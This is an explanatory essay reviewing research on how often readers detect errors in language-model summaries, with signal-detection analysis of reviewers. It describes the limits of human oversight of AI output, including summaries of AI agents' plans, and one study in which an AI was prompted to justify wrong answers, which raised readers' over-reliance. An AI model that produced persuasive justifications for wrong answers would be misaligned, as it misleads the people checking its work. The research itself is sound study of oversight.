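# Whether Readers Catch Errors in Fluent Language-Model Summaries

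## What it means to catch an error in a summary

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can condense a long document into a paragraph within seconds, and many people now read only that paragraph. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025) asked family doctors to read and summarise simulated patient records. The doctors took a median of about seven minutes to read and take in one record, while GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, produced a summary in about 16 seconds.

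The source of a summary is whatever it describes, such as a document, a patient's record, a meeting, or a plan proposed by an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself). Someone who approves a plan after reading only its summary trusts that the summary is right or that they would notice an error. Researchers in medicine, psychology and computer science have measured how often people notice errors in summaries. Their figures depend heavily on what counts as an error and on what the reader could check the summary against.

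### Fabrication, distortion and omission

Suppose that this note is the source:

> An engineer inspected the farm bridge on 4 March. The deck is sound and can carry 3 tonnes. Two bolts on the east side are loose, and nobody should drive across until someone tightens them. The next inspection is due in September.

And suppose that a language model summarises it like this:

> An engineer inspected the farm bridge on 4 March and found the deck sound. The bridge can carry 8 tonnes. The engineer also repainted the railings, and the next inspection is due in September.

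The repainted railings are a fabrication, content in the summary that the source does not support. The 8 tonnes are a distortion, because the source gives a different load limit. The loose bolts are an omission, content that the reader needed but the summary leaves out. Whether something is an omission therefore depends on the reader. A farmer about to drive a tractor across needs to know about the bolts, while a clerk who only wants the date of the next inspection does not.

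In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had emergency physicians compare GPT-4's summaries of 100 hospital visits with the original notes. They classed an error as a fabrication, rather than a distortion, only if the correct value appeared nowhere in the note. One summary distorted the note by reporting a positive result for an eye-movement test that had come out negative. Another fabricated follow-up appointments with rheumatology and neurology that the note never mentioned. A third left out a concern about a Tylenol overdose.

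The physicians found distortions in 10% of the summaries, fabrications in 42% and omissions in 47%. These rates are for GPT-4, a 2023 model, and the fabrication rate is partly due to the study's set-up. In the most common kind of fabrication, with 15 cases, GPT-4 filled in blanks left where patients' personal details had been removed. The study's definitions are less dated than its rates. Before discussing their disagreements, the physicians agreed on distortions 95.8% of the time and on omissions 91.9% of the time. The gap is small, but we would expect one if identifying an omission depends on judging what the reader needs.

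Many papers use the word hallucination for some or all of this, but they disagree on its scope. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, split it into intrinsic hallucination, which misrepresents material in the source, and extrinsic hallucination, which adds material from outside. These correspond roughly to distortion and fabrication. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their sample were wrong, but they noted that added material can be true. In one of their examples, a model correctly gave 2016 as the year of a London mayoral election, although the news article did not contain the year. A fabrication is therefore content without support in the source, whether or not it is true, and a reader who knows the subject well may find nothing wrong with it.

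*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction between errors about the world and departures from the source, and describes how categories overlap from paper to paper. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which tests automatic methods of finding hallucinations, counts a dropped hedge as a hallucination, as when "may rise" becomes "will rise". This is better called a distortion, because the hedge is lost but the claim survives in altered form. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (January 2026) also reports a distortion as a hallucination, in a summary that has "severe" in place of "moderate" for a patient's narrowed heart valve. Readers who compare hallucination rates across papers without checking the definitions may be comparing different things.

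### What the reader can check against

A reader who has the source can in principle find all three kinds of error. Fabrications and distortions can be found by checking the summary's statements against the source, but finding an omission requires starting from the source and asking what the summary should have included. In the bridge example, nothing in the summary would lead a reader to the bolts. The source can also be a recording. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, a 2025 study of software that writes up medical consultations, a physician graded the summaries while listening to the consultations and referring to transcripts.

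Often the reader saw the source earlier and now works from memory, as when a doctor checks an AI-written note after the patient has left. The reader can still catch all three kinds of error, but only where they remember the source well enough. The engineer who inspected the bridge would probably notice at once that the summary left out the loose bolts, but a month later might not notice that the figure of 8 tonnes was wrong. *FABLES* (2024), a study of summaries of whole books, recruited people who had already read the books for pleasure, because paying people to read them afresh would have cost too much. Its annotators also supplied quotations from the books as evidence for their judgements, so the study tests memory combined with access to the source.

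A reader who never saw the source can rely only on prior knowledge and contradictions within the summary. Neither helps with the repainted railings, which are plausible. Someone who knows farm bridges might doubt the 8 tonnes. If the summary also mentioned a sign at the bridge with a 3-tonne limit, any careful reader could see that something was wrong, but not which figure to believe.

Baker and Anderson (1981), in *Effects of Inconsistent Information on Text Processing*, tested whether readers could find a contradiction when told to look for one, and whether they had noticed it on first reading. They gave 90 college students short history passages, some with a single word changed to create a contradiction. For example, a paragraph about a flourishing economy opened by calling it poor. Afterwards they told the students that some passages contained contradictions, showed them the paragraphs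 again and asked them to point to the contradictory sentence. The students found 66% of the contradictions about a main point and 62% of those about a detail. Of the students who found a contradiction, somewhat under two thirds said they had noticed it on first reading.

The students also reported contradictions in about a third of the paragraphs that had none. In a follow-up, 36 other students had to explain their answers in writing, and they reported contradictions in roughly seven in ten of the clean paragraphs. Many of their objections came from prior knowledge, such as a belief that early Muslim society had no serfs. Baker and Anderson suggest that readers first look for contradictions within the text and, when they find none, compare the text with what they already believe. That second check can expose a real error, but it can also lead a reader to reject a correct sentence because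 it states a surprising fact.

Readers can notice some omissions without the source. For *BooookScore* (2023), Chang, Goyal and colleagues hired four experienced proofreaders to read GPT-4's summaries of 100 recent books, without the books, and mark every passage that confused them. The most common complaints were about gaps, such as a summary that introduced "a mysterious man" and never explained who he was. A few were about contradictions, as when a character appeared to marry his brother to their mother. The gaps were noticeable because the text left something visibly unexplained. An omission like that of the bolts leaves no such sign, so a reader without the source can find it only by knowing what an inspection note usually contains and checking for it. People seldom do this unprompted, a tendency psychologists call omission neglect. Smooth prose may make readers even less wary, because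 people partly take ease of reading, which psychologists call processing fluency, as a sign of truth.

### Detection, false alarms and sensitivity

The most obvious measure of a reader's performance is the detection rate, the share of real errors that the reader flags or corrects. But a reader who flags everything has a detection rate of 100%, so measuring performance also requires the false-alarm rate, the share of correct items that the reader flags.

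Suppose 20 of 100 summaries contain an error, and Reviewer A has a detection rate of 45% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. A catches 9 of the 20 flawed summaries and wrongly flags 8 of the 80 correct ones. A approves the other 83, of which 11, or 13%, are flawed. If A had approved everything unread, 20% of the approved summaries would have been flawed, so A's review cut that share by about a third. Each of the 11 is a case of over-reliance, which means accepting an AI output that is wrong.

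Reviewer B has a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 26%. B looks much the better reader, but B also flags far more of everything. To separate the ability to tell wrong from right from the mere readiness to flag, researchers use signal detection theory, which began in the study of perception. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard account. The reader forms some impression of how suspicious each summary is. Flawed summaries tend to seem more suspicious than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. The reader flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold, the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations:

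d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the reader flags flawed and correct summaries equally often. For reviewer A, z(45%) is −0.126 and z(10%) is −1.282, so d′ is about 1.16. The same calculation gives 1.17 for reviewer B. The two reviewers are therefore about equally good at telling wrong summaries from right ones, but B flags more readily. The usual measure of this readiness is c = −½ × (z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)), where a higher c means more reluctance to flag. *Sensitivity or Criterion* (2026), a paper on when language models choose to act, uses this measure.

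| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Approving everything unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed summaries caught, of 20 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Correct summaries wrongly flagged, of 80 | 8 | 21 | 0 |
| Summaries approved | 83 | 65 | 100 |
| Flawed among those approved | 11 (13%) | 6 (9%) | 20 (20%) |
| Right decisions, of 100 | 81 | 73 | 80 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.16 | 1.17 | undefined |
| Reluctance to flag (c) | 0.70 | 0.06 | undefined |

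Plain accuracy can be a misleading measure, as the row of right decisions shows, because by that standard B does worse than someone who reads nothing. Which reviewer to prefer depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. B catches 5 more flawed summaries than A but raises 13 more false alarms, so B is the better choice if a missed error is more than about two and a half times as bad as a needless check. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a 2025 paper on objects that people fail to notice, explains that people can adjust their criterion to the consequences of each mistake. But moving the criterion only trades misses for false alarms. To catch 90% of the errors with A's 10% false-alarm rate, a reviewer would need a d′ of about 2.56, more than twice A's.

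The distinction between sensitivity and reluctance to flag matters for remedies. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a growing reluctance to flag, with sensitivity unchanged. Making inspectors readier to flag can help with that, but would fail if they had become worse at seeing faults. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains how to tell the two apart. Detections fall in both cases, but false alarms rise when sensitivity falls and drop when people grow more reluctant to flag. If readers raise hardly any false alarms to begin with, the two causes can't be told apart, so an experiment needs plenty of correct items as well as flawed ones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the same framework to people who supervise AI systems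 and have to spot inaccurate or unfair outputs.

The measure assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for flawed and correct items, and a simple yes-or-no task cannot test that assumption. It also has no finite value when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%. None of these numbers reflects how serious an error is. In the emergency department study, most errors had little potential for harm, but GPT-4 diagnosed one patient with migraine as having vertigo, probably caused by a stroke.

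### Errors that nobody flags

All these calculations require the true number of errors, which many studies do not have. The doctors who rated GPT-4's summaries for Shemtob and colleagues had the full records and reported 11 inaccuracies. Nobody had planted errors in the summaries, so the number the doctors missed is unknown. The summaries contained about 12 errors if the doctors caught 90% of them, but 44 if they caught only 25%. The same doctors reported 12 inaccuracies in summaries that other doctors had written. This shows equal accuracy only if they were equally good at finding errors in both sets of summaries. They may not have been, because they could tell whether GPT-4 or a doctor had written a summary about 90% of the time.

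The 2026 study of chart summaries has the same gap. Ten physicians left 147 sets of comments and mentioned missing information more often than hallucinations, which shows what physicians notice and report. Chang and colleagues acknowledged the problem. They had proofreaders check one another's marks, and the checks confirmed 79.7% of them, but they did not try to measure how many errors the proofreaders had missed because that would have required a complete list of the errors.

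To count the errors readers miss, researchers usually plant errors in a summary or knowingly leave them there. But the researchers then choose what readers must find, and the errors they choose may be easier or harder to spot than those a model makes by itself. The alternative is to have experts check every summary, as Williams and colleagues did, and treat their joint findings as the full list of errors. This method doesn't count any errors the experts overlook.

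Studies also differ in what they accept as a catch. A reader may suspect an error, locate it, or correct it, and each step is harder than the one before. In Baker and Anderson's experiment, students answered questions about the contradictory content just after reading, and only about a third gave the answer that fitted the rest of the passage. More of them, 41% for main points, gave the answer that fitted the altered word, although some may have noticed the problem and answered from the text as written. When later asked to look for a contradiction, about two thirds could locate it. Researchers who count corrections will therefore tend to report lower detection rates than those who count suspicions, even with the same readers.

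Correcting an error also usually requires the source. One of the summaries GPT-4 wrote for Shemtob and colleagues said that a patient's dose of a diabetes drug was raised because the disease was becoming less well controlled. The doctor who caught the error checked the full record and found that the dose was raised because the patient had tolerated the lower one, and that the repeat blood test had not yet been done. Similarly, a farmer who reads in a summary that an old bridge can carry 8 tonnes may suspect that this is too much. The farmer can't work out from the summary that the limit is 3 tonnes, but can still ask to see the engineer's note.

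## Experiments in which readers have the source

In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) showed readers a clinician's note beside GPT-4's summary of it and asked questions that could be answered from the note. When GPT-4 had made an error that bore on the question, readers answered correctly only 12.5% of the time, compared with 70% when phrases in the summary were linked to the matching passages of the note.

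### Links from the summary to the source

The interface shows the summary and the note side by side. It highlights in light blue each claim in the summary that has a counterpart in the note, and when the reader hovers over a claim, the matching passage turns a deeper blue. A fabrication may have no highlight, but a distortion is usually linked to the passage it distorts, so the reader can compare them. In one case, GPT-4 wrote that a doctor had requested tests to monitor a patient's blood pressure, but the related lines of the note describe her blood pressure as stable and request new cholesterol values.

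GPT-4 also made the links, in a separate step after writing the summary. A link therefore points to text that resembles the claim, which may not be the text GPT-4 used. Physicians reviewed 159 links across ten notes and judged 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong link could persuade a reader that the note supports a claim when it doesn't.

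Twenty-one people took part over video calls, and the analysis covers the 20 who finished. Most came from a patient and family advisory council attached to a university, and their median age was 60. Each person worked both with and without links (a within-subjects design), so differences in medical knowledge between people could not explain the result. In the first phase, they answered four questions about four different notes, two with links and two without. Each question appeared equally often with and without links. All four summaries contained errors that GPT-4 had made by itself, either contradicting the note or going beyond it. In the second phase, participants answered four new questions about summaries that they knew two physicians had verified.

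Kambhamettu and colleagues designed the questions so that a reader had to notice that the summary and the note disagreed, and then resolve the disagreement, to answer correctly. Each question had five options, any number of which could be right, and an answer counted only if the reader ticked exactly the right ones. Someone guessing at random would succeed about 3% of the time.

Under this scoring, a reader who noticed the error but overlooked another option scored zero, the same as a reader who believed the summary, so 12.5% is not the rate at which readers detected errors. In the second phase, the same people answered 75% of the questions correctly with verified summaries and no links. With links, the figure was 90%, a difference small enough to be chance. The gap between 12.5% and 75% gives only a rough idea of how much of the failure came from GPT-4's errors, because the questions in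 the two phases were similar but not identical, and the verified summaries always came second, when people had had some practice.

The percentages are also based on few answers. In the first phase, twenty people answered two questions in each condition. That makes 40 answers per condition, of which 5 were right without links and 28 with them. If all the answers were independent, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 26% without links and from 55% to 82% with them. The real uncertainty is larger, because each person gave two answers per condition and everybody worked on the same four notes. Links clearly helped with these four summaries, but how much they would help with other errors is less certain.

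Lack of time does not explain the failures. People spent an average of 2.9 minutes on each question without links in the first phase, and 1.8 minutes with links. A typical note had about 300 words and its summary about 150, so most people could have read both in full. They also did not sense that anything was wrong. They were about as confident in their answers without links as with them, although they were right more than five times as often when they had links.

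Checking a summary against its source is much more work than reading both. To prepare the verified summaries, Kambhamettu and colleagues had physicians review the summaries and links and propose corrections. The physicians typically spent 10 to 25 minutes on a single summary of about 150 words and its note. That includes time spent on the links and corrections, but it is still several times longer than reading the two texts takes.

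In the last phase, participants read one of their own medical notes with links, without questions to guide them. Six went from the summary to the note, and five went from the note to the summary, often for an explanation of a technical term. Only two used the links mainly to check whether the summary was accurate. The 70% figure therefore applies to people who were asked questions that depended on a disagreement between the two texts. People reading for their own purposes may use the same links but seldom check the summary's accuracy.

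### Physicians who review drafted replies

Patients may miss an error because they don't understand the note, but that explanation doesn't apply to physicians. In a 2025 experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* and described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, Biro and colleagues had 20 practising primary care physicians review AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One had a mistake in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug, although they were textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

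PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that 20 physicians missed, on average, about two thirds of the flawed AI drafts. Each of the four errors got past at least 13 physicians, and the one about the child got past 15. Only one physician corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

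Between 35% and 45% of the physicians, or seven to nine people, sent each flawed draft without changing a word. At least 13 failed to correct each one, so at least four physicians per draft must have edited the text and left the error in. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in real-world pilots clinicians seldom used the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they did use. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, described in Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026), also found that drafts often needed editing because they missed clinical context. Such frequent editing does not by itself show careful review, since a fair number of physicians in the experiment improved the wording of a reply that was still dangerous.

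The drafts were replies rather than summaries, so the detection rate does not apply directly to summaries. In some ways, the task was harder than checking a summary against its source. Physicians had to know already that the vaccination advice was out of date, because the patient's message could not reveal it, and they needed clinical judgement to recognise the signs of the blood clot and the ketoacidosis in the messages. But the source was only a short message and the reader was an expert in its subject, which made the task easier. The finding of over-reliance does apply to summaries, because most of these physicians approved a draft that did not account for the relevant facts, even though they had those facts in front of them and the training to interpret them.

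Edits to the 14 sound drafts would be a poor measure of false alarms, because a physician may just prefer a different wording. So we can't easily tell whether the physicians were bad at telling good drafts from bad ones or merely reluctant to change what the AI had written. Biro and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, suggesting that the physicians became less vigilant because most drafts were fine.

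### Errors that careful readers miss

Unlike the physicians, who had other work to do, the people checking summaries for *STORYSUMM* had only that task. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of story summaries for testing methods of error detection. The researchers took 32 amateur short stories from Reddit, most under a page long, and had GPT and Claude models from 2023 and early 2024 write three summaries of each. They then looked for every summary that misrepresented its story or added something the story did not support. Omissions did not count as errors.

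Three paid annotators, who had passed a trial exercise, judged each of the 96 summaries sentence by sentence and wrote a short reason whenever they marked a sentence as wrong. A summary counted as flawed if at least two of them marked the same sentence. By this standard, 35 summaries were flawed. The annotators agreed almost perfectly, which researchers usually take as a sign that the labels are right.

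Three of the paper's authors, all experienced in research on such errors, then judged the same summaries without seeing the annotators' labels. All three initially agreed on only 46% of the summaries, and they settled their disagreements by discussion. They found 19 flawed summaries that the annotators had passed, and passed 11 that the annotators had marked as flawed. In a third round, new annotators considered possible errors that GPT-4 had suggested. After the authors discarded the mistaken ones, the total number of flawed summaries rose to 60.

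Of those 60 flawed summaries, the annotators had found 35 (58%) and the experts 43 (72%). Both rates would be lower if all three rounds had missed other flawed summaries. An error that only one annotator noticed did not count, so individual annotators may have caught errors in some of the 25 summaries counted as missed. But each figure is the combined result of three people, and one person reading alone would probably have found fewer than the experts did together.

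Subbiah and colleagues observe that readers tend to catch errors about the main events and miss those about small details or twists of meaning, which are easy to skip over but obvious once somebody points them out. In one story the narrator asks a woman to be his valentine, and the summary describes someone who dreams of finding love. By the end of the story it is clear that he invited her in order to kill her and eat her heart. The annotators missed this error. Another summary says that a man rejects the main character and insults her, but in the story the man's husband delivers the insult. Neither the annotators nor the experts caught that error, which was found only in the third round.

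Reviewers who read in the same way can all overlook the same error, so high agreement between them, such as Williams and colleagues reported among emergency physicians, does not show that they found everything. Results also depend heavily on who does the reading. In an early trial, workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, passed 97% of the summaries. Annotators hired through the freelance platform Upwork passed 64%, and the authors passed 45%. A company that relied on the Mechanical Turk workers to test its summaries would have concluded that they were almost free of errors.

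All these models are now long out of date, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models, but the kind of error they made may still be informative. All three annotators caught 9 of the 15 flawed summaries from the three older models, but only 5 of the 20 from the three newer ones. Each of the other 15 from the newer models was missed by one annotator. Subbiah and colleagues expect later models' errors to be even harder to notice. The evidence for this trend is thin, because the newer models summarised different and longer stories, which could alone make errors easier to miss. But it would be unsurprising if developers removed the conspicuous errors first.

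### Full text, extracts and explanations

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of support for judging AI answers in an experiment with 162 members of the American public. Each person judged 15 short answers, such as where a study took place or what it found, that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three popular articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article. A second group saw only the three paragraphs that a standard search method ranked as closest to the answer. The third group saw only an explanation written by a language model.

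Participants in the third group read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. In fact, Irons and colleagues had prompted that AI to justify whatever answer it received. Some of its outputs still contained objections to wrong answers, and the researchers left those in.

The table gives the main results. The first three rows are the averages that Irons and colleagues report. The other rows are approximate figures calculated from those averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

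| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Detection rate | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Wrong among those accepted | 11% | 9% | 21% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Reluctance to flag (c) | 0.35 | 0.07 | 1.15 |

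Accuracy was similar with all three kinds of support, and the differences in the accuracy row could be due to chance. But people with the AI explanation caught only about 40% of the wrong answers, while people with the article caught 74%. The explanation group's overall accuracy was still similar because they hardly ever rejected a correct answer, and 70% of the answers were correct. About one in five of the answers they accepted was wrong, compared with three in ten if they had accepted every answer without reading it.

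Sensitivity is nearly the same in all three groups, but reluctance to flag is much higher with the explanation. This suggests that the explanation made people more willing to accept answers without making them much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. A warning to be more suspicious may not solve the problem, because the bell-curve assumption behind d′ may not hold here. If people rejected the answers that the model's explanation contradicted and accepted those it supported, they had no independent reason for suspicion that a warning could prompt them to act on.

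The explanation also made people trust the system that had produced the answers more. They rated their trust in it at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the group with the full article. But they trusted the explanation itself no more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs. All three groups were about equally sure of their judgements, and as with the medical notes, readers' confidence did not indicate how many errors they had missed.

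Irons and colleagues separated answers that gave a single fact, such as a location, from answers that were closer to summaries because they listed or condensed several points, such as the main finding. For single facts, the kind of support made no clear difference to accuracy. For the summary-like answers, people with the full article were more accurate than people with the explanation. They also scored somewhat higher than people with the three paragraphs, although that difference could be chance. Extracts could plausibly work less well here, because a sentence that draws on a whole article cannot always be checked against three paragraphs of it. This comparison was exploratory, so it needs a separate test.

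The detection rate of 74% is far above the patients' or the physicians' rates, and the materials help to explain why. The system's own answers were accurate in all 15 cases, so Irons and colleagues planted errors by instructing the model to produce plausible wrong answers. Some of these were far from the truth, such as Alberta, Canada, for a study carried out in Scotland. Anyone who searched the article for the location would have seen the mistake. The participants also knew that their only task was to judge whether each answer was correct.

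### Readers who could look and do not

The experiment's exclusion rules also raised the detection rate. Irons and colleagues discarded a participant's judgements about any article the participant had never opened, and replaced participants who left two of the three articles unopened. This was reasonable, since they wanted to compare kinds of support that people had actually used, but it means the 74% describes only readers who opened the source. Outside an experiment, people who never open the source also approve summaries, and they presumably detect errors at a much lower rate.

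In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), eight physicians answered 19 questions about the history of each of eight patients with heart failure. For half of the patients they had only the hospital record, and for the other half they also had a language model's summary that cited the underlying notes. When they had both, they were free to choose which to use, and they relied on the summary alone for 69.5% of the questions. That share was about 83% for questions about past heart procedures but only 28% for questions about reasons to avoid a common class of heart drugs.

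This did not measurably reduce their accuracy. The physicians answered 86.7% of the questions correctly with the summary and 88.1% without it, a difference well within chance. Relying on a mostly accurate summary is sensible. However, Verma and colleagues did not plant any errors, so the experiment cannot show what happens when the summary is wrong about something the physician decides not to look up. The physicians said they valued the references but complained about having to scroll to the bottom of the summary to find them. They asked for references that would appear when they moved the pointer over a statement, much as in the interface that Kambhamettu and colleagues built.

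Readers may not follow ordinary citations either. Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Gradients*, gave 15 students, all used to reading scientific papers, ten minutes to review the evidence for a claim in an AI-written answer. One version had standard citation links and a chat tool that could answer questions about the cited papers. Most students skipped the links and went straight to the chat tool. In the other version, students could click a sentence to see it split into separate claims, with excerpts from the papers for and against each one. They could click again to open the paper at the right passage.

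Afterwards the students rewrote the claim from memory to fit the evidence. A specialist who did not know which version they had used marked the rewrites for faithfulness to the evidence. The average mark was 4.0 when the students had used the excerpts and 2.9 when they had used the chat tool. The students' whole task was to examine the evidence, and easier access to it led to a better understanding of it. The experiment measured understanding rather than missed errors, so it supports the earlier finding about links only indirectly.

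Even a reader who opens the source may come away with the wrong answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a study of people answering questions with ChatGPT's help, reports 30 occasions on which participants checked ChatGPT's sources. On seven of these, ChatGPT was wrong but the participant answered correctly. On four others, the participant gave ChatGPT's wrong answer despite checking. The numbers are tiny, but checking evidently reduces over-reliance without eliminating it. Some of the links did not open or led to irrelevant pages, so a citation does not guarantee that there is anything to check.

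### Natural errors and long sources

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided how often readers would meet an error. All four summaries in the first phase of the links experiment contained one, as did 4 of the 18 draft replies and about 30% of the answers about threatened animals. Natural error rates can be much lower. When Kambhamettu and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise 34 medical notes, doctors reported fabrications in three summaries and claims that went beyond the note in another three at most. The researchers then chose summaries with errors for the first phase, so the figures from that phase apply only when an error is present. Estimating how many errors a reader misses in a month would also require knowing how often the model makes them and whether people check less carefully when errors are rare.

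The sources were also short. The stories in *STORYSUMM* averaged 767 words and the medical notes about 300, so a determined reader could read the whole text several times. A hospital record can contain thousands of notes, and a reader checking one sentence of a summary must first find the relevant notes.

In *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 18 participants summaries of 60 news documents at a time and three versions of a tool for checking them. One version listed the documents in order. The other two arranged them on a large canvas, either by their relation to the summary or by their similarity to one another. The average score rose from 6.3 out of ten tasks with the list to 8.6 with either canvas. Nearly all of the gain came from tasks about relevance, such as identifying the topics in the collection or estimating how many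 documents discussed one of them. Readers can also easily spot an omission on a canvas, where it appears as a cluster of documents with no summary sentence nearby. In one demonstration, such a cluster held 26 of the 60 documents.

However, the layout made little or no reliable difference to whether participants found the claim that the documents contradicted or the one that nothing supported. One reason may be that all three versions displayed a language model's verdict on each claim and the passages behind it, so participants could find the contradicted claim by reading the verdicts. Xu and colleagues intended these verdicts as cues for the reader to question. They did not test whether participants would notice a wrong verdict, which would be the reader's hardest task with 60 documents to search.

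## Experiments in which readers do not have the source

Police officers in several American states file reports that software drafts from body-camera audio. An officer who checks such a draft may have only memory to compare it with, and a colleague who was not at the scene has no memory of the events. Researchers have studied both kinds of reader, usually by testing what they remember, how accurate a text seems to them, or what they would do after reading it. They have seldom asked readers to find errors.

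### Summaries of events that people saw

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, showed people a 25-second animated video in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. Some people saw a stop sign at the junction, and others saw a yield (give-way) sign. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of the video and answered 12 two-option questions, one of which asked which sign they had seen. People who had read an accurate summary answered that question correctly 83.6% of the time. People whose summary named the wrong sign were right 44.8% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

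Press reports differ on the number of participants. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) gives 331, while SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that 331 people completed both sessions and 328 remained after attention checks.

The gap of 39 percentage points overstates the harm, because an accurate summary also reminds people of the right answer. To separate the two effects roughly, suppose that the same share of readers in both groups took the sign from the summary and that the rest answered as they would have without it. The two percentages then imply that this share was about 39% and that the other readers were right 73% of the time. On these assumptions, the accurate summary raised the share of right answers from 73% to 84%, and the misleading one lowered it to 45%.

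People could have answered wrongly for several reasons. Some may never have noticed the sign and learned about it only from the summary. Others may have remembered the right sign but trusted the text over their memory. Others may have come to remember a sign they had not seen. SmarterArticles favours this last explanation, pointing out that 96.6% of answers about whether it was day or night were correct, so people had not forgotten the video. But it is much easier to remember that a scene took place in daylight than to remember a road sign. In all three cases, somebody who had to approve the summary would let the error through.

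The test also did not measure whether readers noticed the error. Some may have chosen the right sign without realising that the summary had named the other one, or chosen the wrong sign despite a moment's doubt. The test offered only two options, so nobody could answer "I don't know" or report that the summary seemed wrong.

Sim and colleagues told some participants that an AI system had written the summary and others that a person had. This made no difference to how often the misleading text deceived them. Participants who trusted AI less, or were more familiar with it, were no more resistant. Knowing that a summary comes from a machine may therefore not protect readers, at least if nobody also tells them to look for errors.

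### Errors in the AI video summaries

The wrong sign in the misleading summaries was an error the researchers planted. They took AI-written summaries and replaced the sentences about details that differed between the two videos with sentences from other AI-written summaries. To see what errors arise without such editing, they had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model from 2025, summarise each video five times. The prompt asked for a factual, neutral text of at least 300 words, without speculation.

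Each of the 20 summaries contained between 7 and 21 errors. Thirteen had inaccuracies that the researchers classed as critical, 18 had less important ones, and 12 had fabrications such as extra pedestrians or vehicles. The summaries left out an average of 51.6% of the central details, and 19 of the 20 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. One said that the pedestrian had never entered the road.

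Two short animations and one prompt are a narrow basis for estimating an error rate, and newer models may do better. The models' most conspicuous error was an omission, whereas the memory experiment tested a distorted detail that a viewer could easily miss. People who had watched a car hit somebody would probably notice if a summary left that out, but the experiment did not test this, and omission neglect gives some reason to doubt it.

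### The misinformation effect

Information that people receive after an event can change what they report about it, which psychologists call the misinformation effect. In a 1974 study recounted by SmarterArticles, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. People gave higher speeds when the question used the word "smashed" than when it used "hit". A week later, those who had been asked the "smashed" question were also more likely to report seeing broken glass, although there was none in the film.

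Sim and colleagues' experiment closely follows one from 1978. Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns showed slides of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction to 1,242 people over five experiments and a pilot. Some participants then received misleading information that changed a stop sign to a yield sign, or the reverse, and they did worse on a later recognition test. The misleading information did more harm when it came just before the test than when it came immediately after the slides. One likely reason is that the original memory had faded by then, while the false detail was fresh.

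In Sim and colleagues' experiment, participants read the summary a day or two after the video and took the test right after reading it, which is the more harmful timing. People read many real summaries at a similar point, such as a meeting recap just before they act on its decisions. The 1978 experiments don't show that checking a summary promptly is safe, because misleading information that came early also had more time to fade before the test.

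Errors can enter readers' memories without such a delay. In *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok, Loftus and colleagues had 180 people read an article, then assigned each to an honest summary, a misleading summary, a discussion with an honest chatbot, a discussion with a misleading chatbot, or no summary or discussion. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them significantly more. PsyPost notes that the study tested only immediate recall, so participants had little time to forget the article. The material also had no personal relevance to them, and people may remember their own meetings or patients better.

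According to PsyPost, the misleading texts also made people less confident in what they remembered correctly. That loss of confidence makes readers less likely to correct an error, because someone who half-remembers that a summary is wrong needs some confidence to say so.

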